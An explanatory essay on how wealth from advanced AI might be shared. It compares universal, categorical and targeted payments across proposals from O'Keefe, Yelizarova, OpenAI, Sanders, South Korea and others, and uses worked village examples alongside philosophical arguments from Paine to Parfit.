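# Targeted or Universal: How to Share Wealth from AI

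## Who would be paid from AI wealth: the proposals and the terms

An AI windfall is an exceptionally large sum of profit or tax revenue from advanced artificial intelligence, some of which its holder intends to share. The idea starts from a forecast that if AI systems come to do much of the work people now do for wages, income will shift from workers to the owners of the systems, chips and data centres, and a few companies and countries may end up with most of it. Since about 2019, researchers, companies and politicians have proposed ways to spread that income more widely, and in 2026 several governments and legislators took up the question.

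Any plan to share wealth from AI has to specify who gets paid. A universal payment gives the same sum to every member of a population, whatever their income. A targeted payment goes only to people who meet a test of need, income or loss. A categorical payment goes to everyone in an easily observed group, such as children or pensioners, including those who are rich.

The choice of payer also narrows the choice of recipients. A state can tax AI companies, or take shares in them, and pay people from the proceeds, but because a parliament answers to its own voters, the money tends to stay within the country. A company, or a foundation it funds, can make a binding pledge in advance to give profits away, and can then give them to anyone. An international fund could collect from many companies and governments and pay individuals in any country.

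*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sorts the plans by how much control people would get over the assets that produce the income. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do practically all the work humans do.) Under a universal basic income, the government gives everyone cash. Under a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), the state holds company shares and passes on the returns, as cash in Alaska and as public services in Norway. Under universal basic capital, each person owns shares. Trammell and Ho rank voluntary giving by the owners lowest for control and know of nobody who proposes to rely on it. Their list covers only universal schemes, which shows how easily a debate about how to share the wealth can assume that everyone should receive it.

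### A pledge and a global dividend

The oldest of the proposals is a pledge. In *The Windfall Clause* (2019), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues asked AI companies to commit to donating a significant part of any extremely large profits, meaning profits that a firm could not earn without economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. They wanted companies to commit before any of them had a serious prospect of such earnings, presumably because companies are more willing to promise money they don't expect to earn soon.

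The proposal included very little about who would receive the money. "Donate" meant, roughly, using the money to benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to harms from the AI that earned it. A foundation could do that by sending a cheque to every adult on earth, funding vaccines, or retraining laid-off clerks. The word "broadly" favours universal payment, while the attention to harms favours paying those who lost most.

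Anna Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, which works on sharing AI wealth, argues that the clause, as a voluntary pledge on profits, is too easy to escape. Companies can shift, hide or reinvest profits to stay indefinitely below a threshold such as 1% of global GDP. Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* instead proposes a global dividend, paid from something like a sovereign wealth fund for all humanity. In this debate, a dividend is a regular payment to individuals from the returns of a publicly owned fund or revenue source. The money might come from shares in AI companies, national taxes, or a levy on large employers that automate away much of their workforce. AI providers would impose the levy as a condition of access.

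Yelizarova argues that every person has a legitimate share in what AI systems produce, because those systems rest on shared infrastructure, public data and a long accumulation of human knowledge. Yet she would begin with the poorest communities and expand as the money grows, so her plan would start as a targeted programme and might remain one for many years. The plan is still a sketch. She calls its institutional form experimental and gives no sum per person.

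### The American plans

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in April 2026. The fund would invest in AI companies and in firms that adopt AI, and would give "every citizen" a stake, including people who own no shares. In *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels quotes the proposal that returns "could be distributed directly to citizens". The passage includes no amount or age limit. OpenAI left the financing to policymakers and companies, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had elsewhere suggested an annual levy on the largest companies of 2.5% of their market value, payable in shares. The Decoder noted that the document deals mostly with the United States, so "every citizen" presumably means every American citizen, which would exclude foreign residents.

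OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the page that introduces the plan, describes the company's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". By 9 June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses, closed the inbox and begun choosing recipients for research grants of up to $100,000, but it announced no step towards the fund.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont went much further. On 18 June 2026 he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825). Any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the Treasury half the company. A firm with 100 shares outstanding would have to issue another 100. In a press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his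 office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations and that a 5% annual payout could provide more than $1,000 "to everyone in America".

The U.S. Senate's text of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would put the money towards "direct payments to the American people" and securing a decent standard of living for "every man, woman and child in the United States", including health care, education and housing, "in such manner as Congress may provide". Although the text is 38 pages long and detailed on matters such as who may sit on the fund's commission, it does not define the American people as citizens or as residents. It also does not specify whether children would get their own cheque, how large a cheque would be, or how to divide the money between cheques and services. The 5% is only an authorisation, so Congress would have to pass further law to spend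 it.

The promised $1,000 fits a payment to every US resident, including children and non-citizens. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or roughly $1,030 for each of the country's 340 million or so residents, so paying everyone $1,000 would leave almost nothing for housing or health care. Divided among only the 270 million or so adults, the same money would come to about $1,300 each. The fund might also lack the cash for these payments. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reports that the fund could not sell its shares and would depend on company dividends, and that Sanders acknowledged many AI firms are not yet profitable.

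Sanders bases the claim on ownership. The bill's findings describe AI as a public resource whose value comes from humanity's collective intelligence, and they cite Alaska's oil dividend, which paid $1,000 per person in 2025, as a precedent. That argument supports paying more people than he proposes. If AI rests on the knowledge of humanity, a Kenyan novelist whose books went into the training data has as good a claim as a Vermont dentist, which is the inference Yelizarova draws.

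In August, BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, listed one sponsor for the bill and no action after its referral to the Senate Finance Committee. Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass under Republican control of Congress. The general idea has wider support. President Donald Trump told reporters in June that "pieces could be given to the American public". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that large and permanent job losses would probably call for long-term income support for a significant fraction of workers. His reason is lost work rather than ownership. Plans such as the AI dividend proposed by Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, also start from the jobs that AI may take.

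### South Korea's national dividend

In South Korea, demand for AI memory chips has already greatly increased the profits of Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, and with them the government's tax receipts. On 11 May 2026 Kim Yong-beom, policy chief to President Lee Jae-myung, proposed on Facebook that part of the gains be "structurally returned to all citizens" as a national dividend. He argued that the whole nation had built the industrial base behind the boom over half a century. This reasoning gives a consistent basis for limiting the dividend to South Koreans.

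According to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yongbeom* (2026), he mentioned several possible uses for the money, including start-up capital for young people, a basic income for farming and fishing communities, support for artists, stronger pensions for the elderly, and education accounts for the move to an AI economy. He left the choice open and insisted that the principle mattered more than any one programme. All citizens would own the gains on this account, but nearly everything on the list is for a particular group. Moon Geum-joo, a lawmaker from the ruling Democratic Party, had already argued in April that rural communities should get a share of the chip boom because farmers and fishermen had borne the cost of the trade agreements that opened foreign markets.

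Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom Calls for Sharing AI Gains Through a Universal Citizen Dividend* (2026) reports that foreign media blamed the post in part for a sharp fall in Korean share prices, and that the opposition People Power Party called it socialist. One of the party's lawmakers asked where chip makers would find money to invest when the boom ended. The presidential office called the post a personal opinion. Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026) reports that two days later Lee wrote that Kim had meant excess tax revenue, and that claims of a plan to hand out company profits were fake news.

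The result was an investment fund. Under the rule announced in August, officials take the average yearly growth of national tax revenue over the past decade as a benchmark, move projected receipts above it into a Future Fund, and draw on the fund when receipts fall short (Jun, 2026, *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund*). This avoids one weakness of the Windfall Clause, since a government knows its own tax receipts, though politicians still argued over how to define the windfall. The fund has four priorities: young people, new growth industries, the regions, and education and talent. The opposition wanted to repay government debt instead. On 2 December the National Assembly passed a budget that creates the fund, and The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026) puts its opening capital at 201.5 trillion won, a little over $150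 billion.

The Democratic Party's chairman, Kim Min-seok, then revived the universal payment, proposing a cash "K-Bonus" funded by excess tax revenue, at a time when real household incomes had fallen 2.1% in a year. Kim Bo-kyoung (2026), in *Chip boom, shrinking incomes*, reports an estimate of about 150,000 won ($114) per person, for a total of 7.8 trillion won, which implies payments to all 52 million people in the country. Next year's spending plan contains no such payment, and Rhie Sang-min of the Fiscal Reform Institute told her that the government would need a supplementary budget to make one. As of 6 December, South Korea had a very large fund but no dividend.

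### One village, three ways to pay

The terms used to judge these plans come from research on ordinary welfare programmes. In an invented example, a village of 100 households has money to share, and its council wants to help the poorest 20.

The council can pay every household, pay only households with children, or try to identify the poor. To find households with children, it needs only a birth register. To identify the poor, it could use a means test, which checks actual income or assets and works where people have payslips and bank accounts. Where most people farm or trade for cash, the council would more likely use a proxy means test, a formula that predicts a household's living standard from visible traits such as housing and possessions. The formula will make mistakes, because a family that lost its income last month may still own a motorbike, and a comfortable family may live in an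 old house.

Suppose the council admits the 20 households that look poorest on the formula, but five never collect the money because they did not hear of it, could not fill in the form or were ashamed to ask.

| Households | Universal: paid | Categorical (with children): paid | Targeted: passed the test | Targeted: paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest 20 | 20 | 14 | 12 | 9 |
| Second 20 | 20 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
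| Middle 20 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Fourth 20 | 20 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Richest 20 | 20 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| **All 100** | **100** | **50** | **20** | **15** |
| Exclusion error | 0% | 30% | 40% if all collected | 55% |
| Inclusion error | 80% | 72% | 40% if all collected | 40% |

Exclusion error is the share of intended recipients who are not paid. The targeted programme misses 11 of the poorest 20 households, eight because the formula rejected them and three because they passed but never collected the payment. Inclusion error is the share of those paid who were not intended recipients, which is six of 15 here. Take-up is the share of eligible households that receive the payment, which is 15 of 20, or 75%. The two errors have different denominators. If *N* households are intended, *P* are paid and *C* are both, the exclusion error is (*N* − *C*)/*N* and the inclusion error is (*P* − *C*)/*P*. They are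 equal when the programme pays as many households as it intends to reach.

Both errors depend on whom the council meant to pay, and people disagree about who should be paid from AI wealth. The universal payment has an inclusion error of 80% only because the council aimed to help the poorest 20. If the money is a return on something all the villagers own, every household is an intended recipient, including the richest, and the error is zero. Someone who accepts Sanders's account of ownership and someone who shares Amodei's worry about lost work could therefore disagree completely about how well the council had done, even when looking at the same column.

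The administrative cost ratio is the cost of running a programme divided by the money it pays out. A council that spends $1,000 on clerks and records to hand out $10,000 has a ratio of 10%. Clawback means recovering a payment from better-off people, through tax or by shrinking the payment as income rises. For example, the council might pay all 100 households and tax the money back from the 20 best-off. Political durability is whether a programme keeps its value and coverage through changes of government and budget crises.

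### Where the cut-off falls

The council chose to admit 20 households. It could have kept the same formula and the same aim, the poorest 20, and admitted more or fewer. Leaving take-up aside:

| Households admitted | Of the poorest 20, admitted | Exclusion error | Inclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 65% | 30% |
| 20 | 12 | 40% | 40% |
| 40 | 17 | 15% | 57.5% |
| 60 | 19 | 5% | 68% |
| 100 | 20 | 0% | 80% |

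The formula is equally good in every row, and only the cut-off changes. A higher cut-off includes more poor people, but also more people who are not poor, and at 100 the programme is universal. Critics of targeting can cite the 65% from the same table that defenders cite for the 5%.

Changing the definition of poor affects the error rates just as much. Suppose the council had meant to help the poorest 40 households and still admitted the same 20. Of those, 17 would now be intended recipients, so the inclusion error would fall from 40% to 15%. The exclusion error would rise from 40% to 57.5%, because 23 of the 40 would get nothing. The rates would change while every household's payment stayed the same. Even a perfect formula would miss half of the 40, because the budget covers only 20 households.

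Yelizarova's global dividend would move down the second table as its funding grew. Its first cut-off would apply to communities, while the council's applies to households. Because many poor people live in places that are better off on average, the dividend could miss most of the world's poor in its early years, even if it paid very few comfortable people.

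## The case for paying everyone the same amount

Paying rich households looks wasteful if the money is aid for the poor, but many defenders of universal payment regard it as income from property that everyone owns. A company does not check what its shareholders earn before it sends them a dividend. The American basic-income campaigner Scott Santens, in *Universal Basic Income Is Your Productivity Dividend*, gives one of the fullest recent versions of the argument. With its unstated steps filled in, it runs as follows:

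1. Most of what AI systems can do comes from knowledge, technology and writing that earlier generations and billions of living people produced, and from research that taxpayers funded.
2. Nobody can work out how much each person contributed.
3. When people make or inherit something together and nobody can divide it by contribution, each of them owns an equal share.
4. So each person owns an equal share of the part of AI's earnings that comes from this common stock.
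5. Owners receive their return whatever their income.
6. So everyone should receive the same payment, including the rich.

Santens moves from the second premise to the fourth in one line, "everyone contributed, and therefore everyone should benefit". He also founded the AI Pledge for Humanity, whose signatories call universal basic income "the rightful dividend from our shared technological inheritance". More than 1,000 people have signed, including former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They promise to invest "meaningfully" from their AI earnings in making this dividend real, but the pledge sets no percentage.

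### From land to knowledge

The argument began in 1797, when the English-born revolutionary pamphleteer Thomas Paine wrote in *Agrarian Justice* that the earth in its uncultivated state was the common property of the human race. Farmers own the improvements they make, he reasoned, but those improvements can't be separated from the land, so landowners also hold everyone else's share and owe the community a ground-rent for it. Paine proposed collecting the rent when owners died, by taking a tenth of each estate and about twice that from estates that passed to distant relatives or strangers. The money would go into a national fund that paid every person £15 at 21 and £10 a year from age 50.

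Paine wanted these payments to go "to every person, rich or poor" because they replaced an inheritance each person had lost. He called them "a right, and not a charity", and said anyone who did not want the money could return it to the fund.

But Paine also limited the claim. In his inscription to the French edition, he distinguished natural property, such as earth, air and water, from property that people invent. He thought invented property could not be shared equally because people never contribute to it in equal proportion. An AI model is plainly an invention, so anyone who extends Paine's argument to AI has to show that inherited knowledge is more like natural property than invented property.

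The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, a prominent defender of basic income, argues that today's real income is largely a gift from nature and from past generations, who left behind capital, technology and institutions, rather than the product of today's workers. He concludes that all members of society are entitled to it. The Basic Income Earth Network summarises his essay in *Philippe van Parijs, "Basic Income And Social Democracy"*.

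In a reply to Van Parijs in Boston Review, Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics and a founder of AI research, compared the richest countries with the poorest. He concluded that social capital, meaning roughly the knowledge and institutions that members of a society share, produces about 90% of income in the rich ones. By that reasoning, a flat tax of 90% would return that wealth to the members of society, who own it together. But he thought 70% would be enough in the United States to pay for all government programmes and an equal payment to everyone.

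The politicians who have taken up the argument since then disagree about what the public contributed. Sanders points to everyday writing, and told an audience in June that "every tweet that you send out" is part of AI, Fortune (2026) reported. Kim Yong-beom points instead to South Korea's industrial base. The Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom* (2026) quotes him arguing that the market will not spread the gains by itself, because people who already own productive assets will do well while much of the middle class may get only indirect benefits, such as a stronger currency. His model was Norway, which put its oil revenue into a fund in the 1990s. He said South Korea had spent its extra tax revenue without a plan during the chip boom of 2021 and 2022.

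In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026) proposed a permanent National AI Dividend Fund. It would expand the UK Sovereign AI Fund and take a share of the gains when public capital, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help a private company create value. *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* (Byrne, 2026) lists what the state supplies, including grid connections, planning permission, research money, government contracts and datasets. Byrne's claim is narrower than Sanders's because it treats the public as an investor in particular companies, and it is easier to defend because the state can identify what it contributed. But a state's return on an investment normally goes to its treasury, so his argument alone does not justify equal payments. He has considered something close to them, however. A Fabian Society review of one of his books describes a plan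 for universal basic capital that, in its most radical form, might give £10,000 to every 25-year-old, much as Paine would have given £15 at 21.

These arguments don't settle what share of an AI company belongs to everyone. Paine estimated that cultivation had made land ten times as valuable, and he set the common share at a tenth. Sanders's bill would take half, and Simon's reasoning points to nine-tenths. If half of the companies is worth $7 trillion, as Sanders estimates, a 5% annual payout would give each US resident about $200 with Paine's share, $1,030 with Sanders's and $1,850 with Simon's. There may be no correct share. A model needs both the public's writing and its engineers' work to be worth anything, so each side could claim credit for all of its value.

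### What a payment without a test avoids

People who reject common ownership can still favour universal payment for practical reasons. A universal programme doesn't have to judge how poor anyone is, so it can't wrongly reject people for not being poor enough. In the invented village, a universal payment would have included the eight poor households that the formula excluded. Real universal programmes still miss some people, such as those without identity papers or a bank account.

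Universal payments also reduce stigma, because collecting one reveals nothing about the recipient. Paine thought it best to pay everyone "to prevent invidious distinctions".

A universal payment also avoids penalising people who earn more. Suppose a means-tested payment shrinks by 50 cents for every extra dollar of earnings. A cleaner who takes on $200 of extra shifts loses $100 of the payment, which has the same effect as a 50% tax on top of ordinary taxes. With a universal payment, she would lose only the ordinary taxes on her extra earnings. If the government paid for the scheme by raising income tax, part of the penalty would return as higher taxes, for her or for others. A dividend from a public fund does not need that tax increase, so this advantage is larger for AI wealth than for an ordinary basic income.

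Santens applies similar reasoning to payments for people who lose their jobs to AI. He calls unemployment insurance "a net with holes" because it does nothing for a parent at home, a retired person or a worker whose pay has stagnated for decades.

The political argument is that a payment lasts longer when everyone has a reason to defend it. The economist Amartya Sen wrote in a 1995 essay on targeting that "benefits meant exclusively for the poor often end up being poor benefits". He argued that poor people often lack the political influence to protect a programme that serves only them. If surgeons and journalists receive the same cheque as cleaners, a government that cuts it will face complaints from all of them. But a universal payment costs far more than a targeted one of the same size per person, so a government also saves more by cutting it.

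Byrne wants people to have a stake in AI as well as in the payment. He cites a King's College London poll in which 65% of the British public expected the economic benefits of AI to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7% expected them to be shared fairly. He fears that workers who expect nothing from AI will be slow to adopt it and that British productivity will suffer. A dividend might help, though a modest one would hardly reassure someone who expects to lose their job.

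### Foreigners, children, the unborn and the very rich

Foreigners are the hardest case for Santens and Sanders. Santens starts from text that billions of people wrote and concludes that "every American rightfully receives a universal dividend", although most of those billions are not American. Sharing the 5% payout from Sanders's fund among everyone in the world would shrink each payment to about $42.

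Some advocates accept that the argument applies across borders. Equal Right's *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* proposes a Global AI Commons Fund on the grounds that companies took training data from many countries and that AI is affecting jobs in many countries. Global Solutions Initiative's *Building global citizenship through global basic income and progressive global taxation* applies the line of thought that began with Paine to all citizens of the world.

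| Advocate | Basis of the common claim | Who shares the claim on that basis | Proposed recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paine | Uncultivated land | Everyone | Everyone in the country at 21, and again from 50 |
| Simon | A country's social capital | Members of that society | Everyone who lives there |
| Santens | Inherited technology, training data, public research | Humanity, and US taxpayers for the research | Americans, with less for children |
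| Sanders | Humanity's collective knowledge | Humanity | Everyone in America |
| Kim | South Korea's industrial base | South Koreans | South Korean citizens |
| Equal Right | Training data from many countries | Humanity | Eligible citizens of a state, a country or the world |

Simon, like Kim, can consistently limit payments to one country, because he bases people's claim to a share on what their society built. But his own evidence makes that limit look arbitrary. If 90% of a person's income depends on the society they belong to, then being born in a rich one is itself an unearned gift. Sanders could answer that only national governments can tax AI companies and pay people reliably. That would be a good reason to start with national payments, but it would not show that foreigners own no share of the wealth.

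Children have a full claim if the payment is based on inheritance, since an infant inherits human knowledge as much as an adult does, but almost none if it is based on contribution. Paine spoke of inheritance but would still have paid nothing to people under 21. Santens proposes about $1,400 a month for each adult and $500 for each child, which would lift American households above the poverty line. The smaller amount makes sense if the aim is to cover living costs, because a child costs less to keep. But a child who inherits company shares receives the same dividend per share as an adult, so Santens is mixing need into an argument about ownership.

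People not yet born would also inherit, which is a reason to spend only a fund's returns. Lib Dem Voice's *A Liberal answer to artificial intelligence* proposes a Citizens' Ownership Fund that would pay every citizen a dividend and preserve the capital, as Alaska's fund does. The Labour MP Anna Gelderd (2026), in *Britain must control the value created from our own data*, likewise wants the wealth from national data to serve future generations. To keep the payment per person constant after inflation, a fund can pay out no more than its real rate of return minus population growth. A fund that earns 5% after inflation while the population grows by 0.5% a year can pay out about 4.5%. A fund that earned 4% and paid out 5% would lose about two-fifths of its real value in 50 years, even with a stable population. But if AI makes later generations much richer, saving for them would transfer money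 from poorer people to richer ones.

Paying the very rich is less of a problem. Paine's payment came on top of whatever property a person already had, so wealth did not weaken the claim. The richest 1% of Americans would receive only 1% of the money. Most of the money that would otherwise go to the poor goes to people with middle incomes under a universal payment, and the case for targeting depends mainly on whether they should receive it.

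### Cash or public services

Equal ownership does not obviously require equal cheques. Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill allows for services as well as cash, though his office expects the cash to come first. Santens objects that nobody gives stockholders food or housing on the grounds that they can't be trusted with cash.

The comparison with stockholders supports his argument less than it seems to. Stockholders usually cannot insist on a dividend, because a company's board may reinvest the profits instead. A stockholder who wants cash can then sell some shares, but a citizen with a stake in a public fund probably could not. Stockholders also vote. If citizens own a fund in the same sense, each has an equal say in how to use the money, and a majority could choose to spend it on hospitals rather than dividends.

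Spending on services also changes who benefits. Hospitals spend most of their money on the sick, so people with an equal right to treatment receive very unequal amounts. Owners might still agree to this in advance, as insurance. Cash is better for people who live far from a good hospital or who need something the state does not provide. Equal Right would divide the money between a cash dividend and spending on retraining, local economies and public services.

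### Whether a shared origin gives an equal claim

The third premise, that people own equal shares in what they made or inherited together, is the most disputable. Every trade uses inherited knowledge. A baker relies on techniques that countless people developed, yet few would say that everyone owns part of the bakery. Knowledge also differs from land in a way that matters to Paine's argument. His payment compensated people for losing the use of land that others had fenced, but everyone can still read an encyclopedia after a company trains a model on it.

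A defender can reply that the loss comes later, when the model competes with the translators and illustrators whose work went into it. This restores the parallel with the fenced field, but it gives these workers a larger claim than people whose work AI has not affected. Payment for data has a similar problem. Raghavan and Schneier (2023), in *The AI Dividend*, proposed that big technology companies pay the American people a fee for using their data without permission. A prolific novelist presumably supplied more data than a young child. Santens answers that nobody can trace the contributions, but not knowing their size does not make them equal. Equal shares may be the fairest workable rule, though that is a weaker justification than a property right.

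Van Parijs has a better reply, because it does not depend on what each person contributed. If most income is a gift that no living person earned, nobody can claim more of that gift as a reward for effort. The baker keeps a return on her own work and shares the inherited part of her income through tax, as AI companies do. In *Real Freedom for All* (1995), Van Parijs argued that a just society gives the greatest possible real freedom to those who have least of it. He would tax at the rates that raise the most revenue sustainably and divide the money equally. On this view, income from AI is a very large example of the unearned gift contained in nearly all income.

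This rules out paying some people more because they deserve it, but leaves open paying them more because they need it. Three siblings who inherit a house would normally split it equally, yet if one of them cannot walk, the other two might reasonably agree to give her more. A defender of equal payments can answer that disability benefits and public health care should meet her needs, so her share can stay equal. That answer works in Norway, but in a country without such services, the dividend might be the only public money she gets.

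## The case for paying those in greatest need

Defenders of targeted payment would divide an AI windfall much as the siblings might divide the house, giving more to whoever needs more. They don't need a theory of who owns AI, but they do assume that money is limited, that an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, and that officials can identify the poor well enough to direct more money to them. On those assumptions, the poor should receive more, and perhaps all of the money if the sum is small.

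### Whether money will be short

Even if AI makes the world enormously rich, the cash available for payments could be small compared with the value of the companies. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), a critique of Senator Sanders's fund, points out that technology companies reinvest most of their profits, and that a 5% annual dividend is roughly ten times what their shares typically pay in cash. At 0.5%, $7 trillion in shares would yield $35 billion a year, or about $100 for each US resident. The same money would give the poorest tenth of Americans about $1,000 each.

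Governments would also have other uses for the money. Reason (2026), an American libertarian magazine, describes a scenario in which AI leaves 2 to 3 million people jobless at a time, who all need support such as unemployment benefits and food assistance. In another, 4 to 5 million young people start in worse-paid jobs or find no work, so tax receipts fall while benefit costs rise.

Faster growth would only partly relieve pressure on the budget. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates that if AI added half a percentage point to annual productivity growth for 30 years, US federal debt would still rise from 101% of GDP to about 136%, instead of the 175% in official projections. Most of the improvement comes from public spending growing more slowly than the economy. If Congress let spending keep pace, as it usually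 has, much of the improvement would disappear.

### What an extra dollar does

Economists usually assume that each extra dollar adds less to a person's welfare than the one before. In the simplest common model, welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, so an extra dollar adds 1/*c* to the welfare of someone who consumes *c* dollars a year. It therefore adds 50 times as much for a person living on $1,000 as for one living on $50,000.

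A more general version sets the value of a dollar at 1/*c*^η, where η (eta) measures how quickly the value falls. The logarithm is the case η = 1. The British Treasury has used 1.3 in its guidance on public spending, which raises the ratio from 50 to about 160, while a value of 0.5 lowers it to about 7. Nobody can measure η precisely, but at any plausible value the poor person gains much more. The model assumes that people with the same income get the same benefit from a dollar, which is untrue of people with serious illnesses or disabilities.

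### Finding the poor well enough

To justify targeting, a programme has to do better than a universal one even with its mistakes about who is poor. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) tests this with household surveys from 34 countries, home to 76% of the world's extremely poor people, defined as those living on less than $2.15 a day, adjusted for local prices. It trains a formula that works like a proxy means test but also sets the size of each household's payment. Paying by that formula would cut extreme poverty in the 34 countries from 13% to 1% for $211 billion a year. The other amounts in the table are calculated from the ratios in the paper.

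| How the money goes out | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Exact top-ups, if officials knew every household's living standard | about $53 billion |
| Formula, with payments that vary by household | $211 billion |
| Formula, with one size of payment | about $290 billion |
| Payments that depend only on where people live | about $305 billion |
| The same sum for everyone in a country, set country by country | about $370 billion |
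| The full poverty-line income for everyone | about $1.1 trillion |

The formula is crude, costing four times as much as targeting with perfect knowledge would, but it costs only 19% as much as a universal basic income at the poverty line. That comparison overstates the savings from targeting, because most people already have some or all of a poverty-line income and don't need the full amount. Compared with a universal payment just large enough to reach the 1% target in each country, the formula saves 43%. It saves very little in some of the poorest countries, presumably because most people there are poor or nearly so.

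These are estimates of what is technically feasible. Existing programmes use cruder formulas, and their payments are too small to lift more than a few households out of poverty. The money would also have to be new, because taking it from other services could make the same people poorer.

Scaled up to the whole world, the cost is $304 billion a year, or 0.28% of global GDP. Brookings' *End of extreme poverty* puts the cost at 0.3% of global GDP, equal to 14% of what the world's billionaires gained in 2025. If Sanders's fund did pay out $350 billion a year, it could nearly end extreme poverty, whereas splitting the money equally across the world would give each person only $42 a year.

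### Efficiency or justice

Two principles can support paying the poor more. On the efficiency view, the aim is to produce the most welfare per dollar, and the poor come first only because a dollar does more for them. On the priority view, justice requires helping the worst off, even if this somewhat reduces total welfare.

In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit defined the priority view, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. He compared the badly off to people at high altitude, who struggle to breathe whether or not anyone else is lower down. On this view, a poor family's claim on AI wealth would be just as strong if there were no AI billionaires. The view also affects how one judges a programme as the economy grows. Dynan and colleagues ask whether people would regard the safety net as weaker if rising incomes lifted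 poor families above the income limits for benefits. That outcome could satisfy someone who accepts Parfit's view, but not someone who cares about the gap between rich and poor.

The American philosopher John Rawls went further in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), arguing that inequalities of income and wealth are just only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. He meant this as a test for the basic institutions of one society, so applying it to a single payment or to the whole world requires further argument.

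The two principles can conflict over the sibling who cannot walk. Suppose $1,000 would make little difference to her, because the wheelchair she needs costs far more, but the same amount would pay for a course that gets her brother a better job. Efficiency favours giving the money to him, while priority may favour giving it to her, depending on how much extra weight she gets.

For people whose only problem is lack of money, the two principles mostly agree. Paying only those just below the poverty line, who need a few cents a day, should be the cheapest way to reduce the number of poor people, but it leaves the poorest where they are. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* instead uses a formula that minimises the total shortfall below the line, which directs at least as much support to poorer households. This turned out to cost no more for a given cut in the poverty rate. The gain in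 average log consumption, a common stand-in for welfare, was also only 1% smaller than under a formula designed to raise it.

Mistakes can make the principles conflict again. Suppose that household incomes in the invented village's five groups of 20, from poorest to richest, are $1,000, $1,500, $2,000, $3,000 and $6,000. The council has $10,000 to give away and divides it equally among the households it pays.

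| Who gets the money | Each payment | Share going to the poorest 20 | Total welfare gain (sum of logs) | Lowest income afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 households | $100 | 20% | 5.2 | $1,100 |
| The 15 that pass the test and collect | $667 | 60% | 6.6 | $1,000 |
| Exactly the poorest 20 | $500 | 100% | 8.1 | $1,500 |

The flawed test beats the universal payment by about a quarter on total welfare, even though it misses 11 of the 20 poorest households. But those 11 households get nothing, so anyone who cares only about the worst-off household should prefer the universal payment. Targeting can therefore be more efficient even with a high error rate, but the strictest form of the priority argument supports it only if the test is nearly perfect. Rema Hanna and Benjamin Olken made a similar comparison with real households in Indonesia and Peru.

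The priority view does not always lead to targeting. Van Parijs also starts from those with the least freedom, but he argues for paying everyone equally. Rawls disagreed with him about people who choose not to work, and wrote that those who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves. That objection is much weaker if AI takes most of the jobs.

### Existing benefits instead of a dividend

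The economist Daron Acemoglu, who studies automation, made the budget argument in a 2019 article, *Why Universal Basic Income Is a Bad Idea*. He preferred to pay only people with incomes below $1,000 a month, at a fraction of the cost of giving every American that amount. Hilary Hoynes and Jesse Rothstein found the same year that a basic income would send much more of its money to middle-income households than existing American programmes do. Both articles predate the current AI proposals and concern payments financed from ordinary taxes. The objection to universal payments is strongest where a dividend would replace existing benefits, because poor families could then end up with less.

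Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that countries already know how to support people without jobs, and that productive technology makes this easier to pay for. Most Americans are not working at any given time, a group that includes children, retired people and full-time carers. But the welfare state he defends includes free education and guaranteed health care, which also serve rich people, so his argument supports paying people by circumstance, such as childhood or old age, more than it supports means tests.

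Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* bases the choice on how many people lose work. In its milder scenario, the company's priority is to expand unemployment insurance, with extra help for particular industries and relief for basic needs. It considers a basic income or a wealth fund only for unprecedented unemployment, and admits it is less certain about what to do in that case. Senator Ron Wyden's Senate Finance Committee white paper on taxing data centres (2026) would likewise direct the money to the communities and workers most affected. This approach selects people by what they have lost, so some who qualify will be better off than others who don't.

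### A survey of 1,041 people

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports a 2026 survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries, run with the Windfall Trust. Asked why AI's benefits should be shared, 46% chose the reason that AI is built on shared human knowledge, 32% chose compensation for lost jobs, and 13% chose payment for personal data. Santens and Sanders use the most popular reason to argue for paying everyone.

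But when the questions turned to who should get the money, most people chose need:

- 55% would give more to fewer people in genuine need when budgets are limited.
- 64% would serve the poorest regions first, even if AI did not cause their poverty.
- 65% would launch where need is greatest, even if that made distribution slower.

These answers conflict less than they seem to. The 46% and the 55% could be almost entirely different people, since the two groups need to share only 1% of the sample. Someone can also hold both views if they think that everyone has a claim and that the hungriest should collect first. Serving the poorest regions first doesn't rule out serving others later, and Yelizarova's plan would also start with the poorest and then expand.

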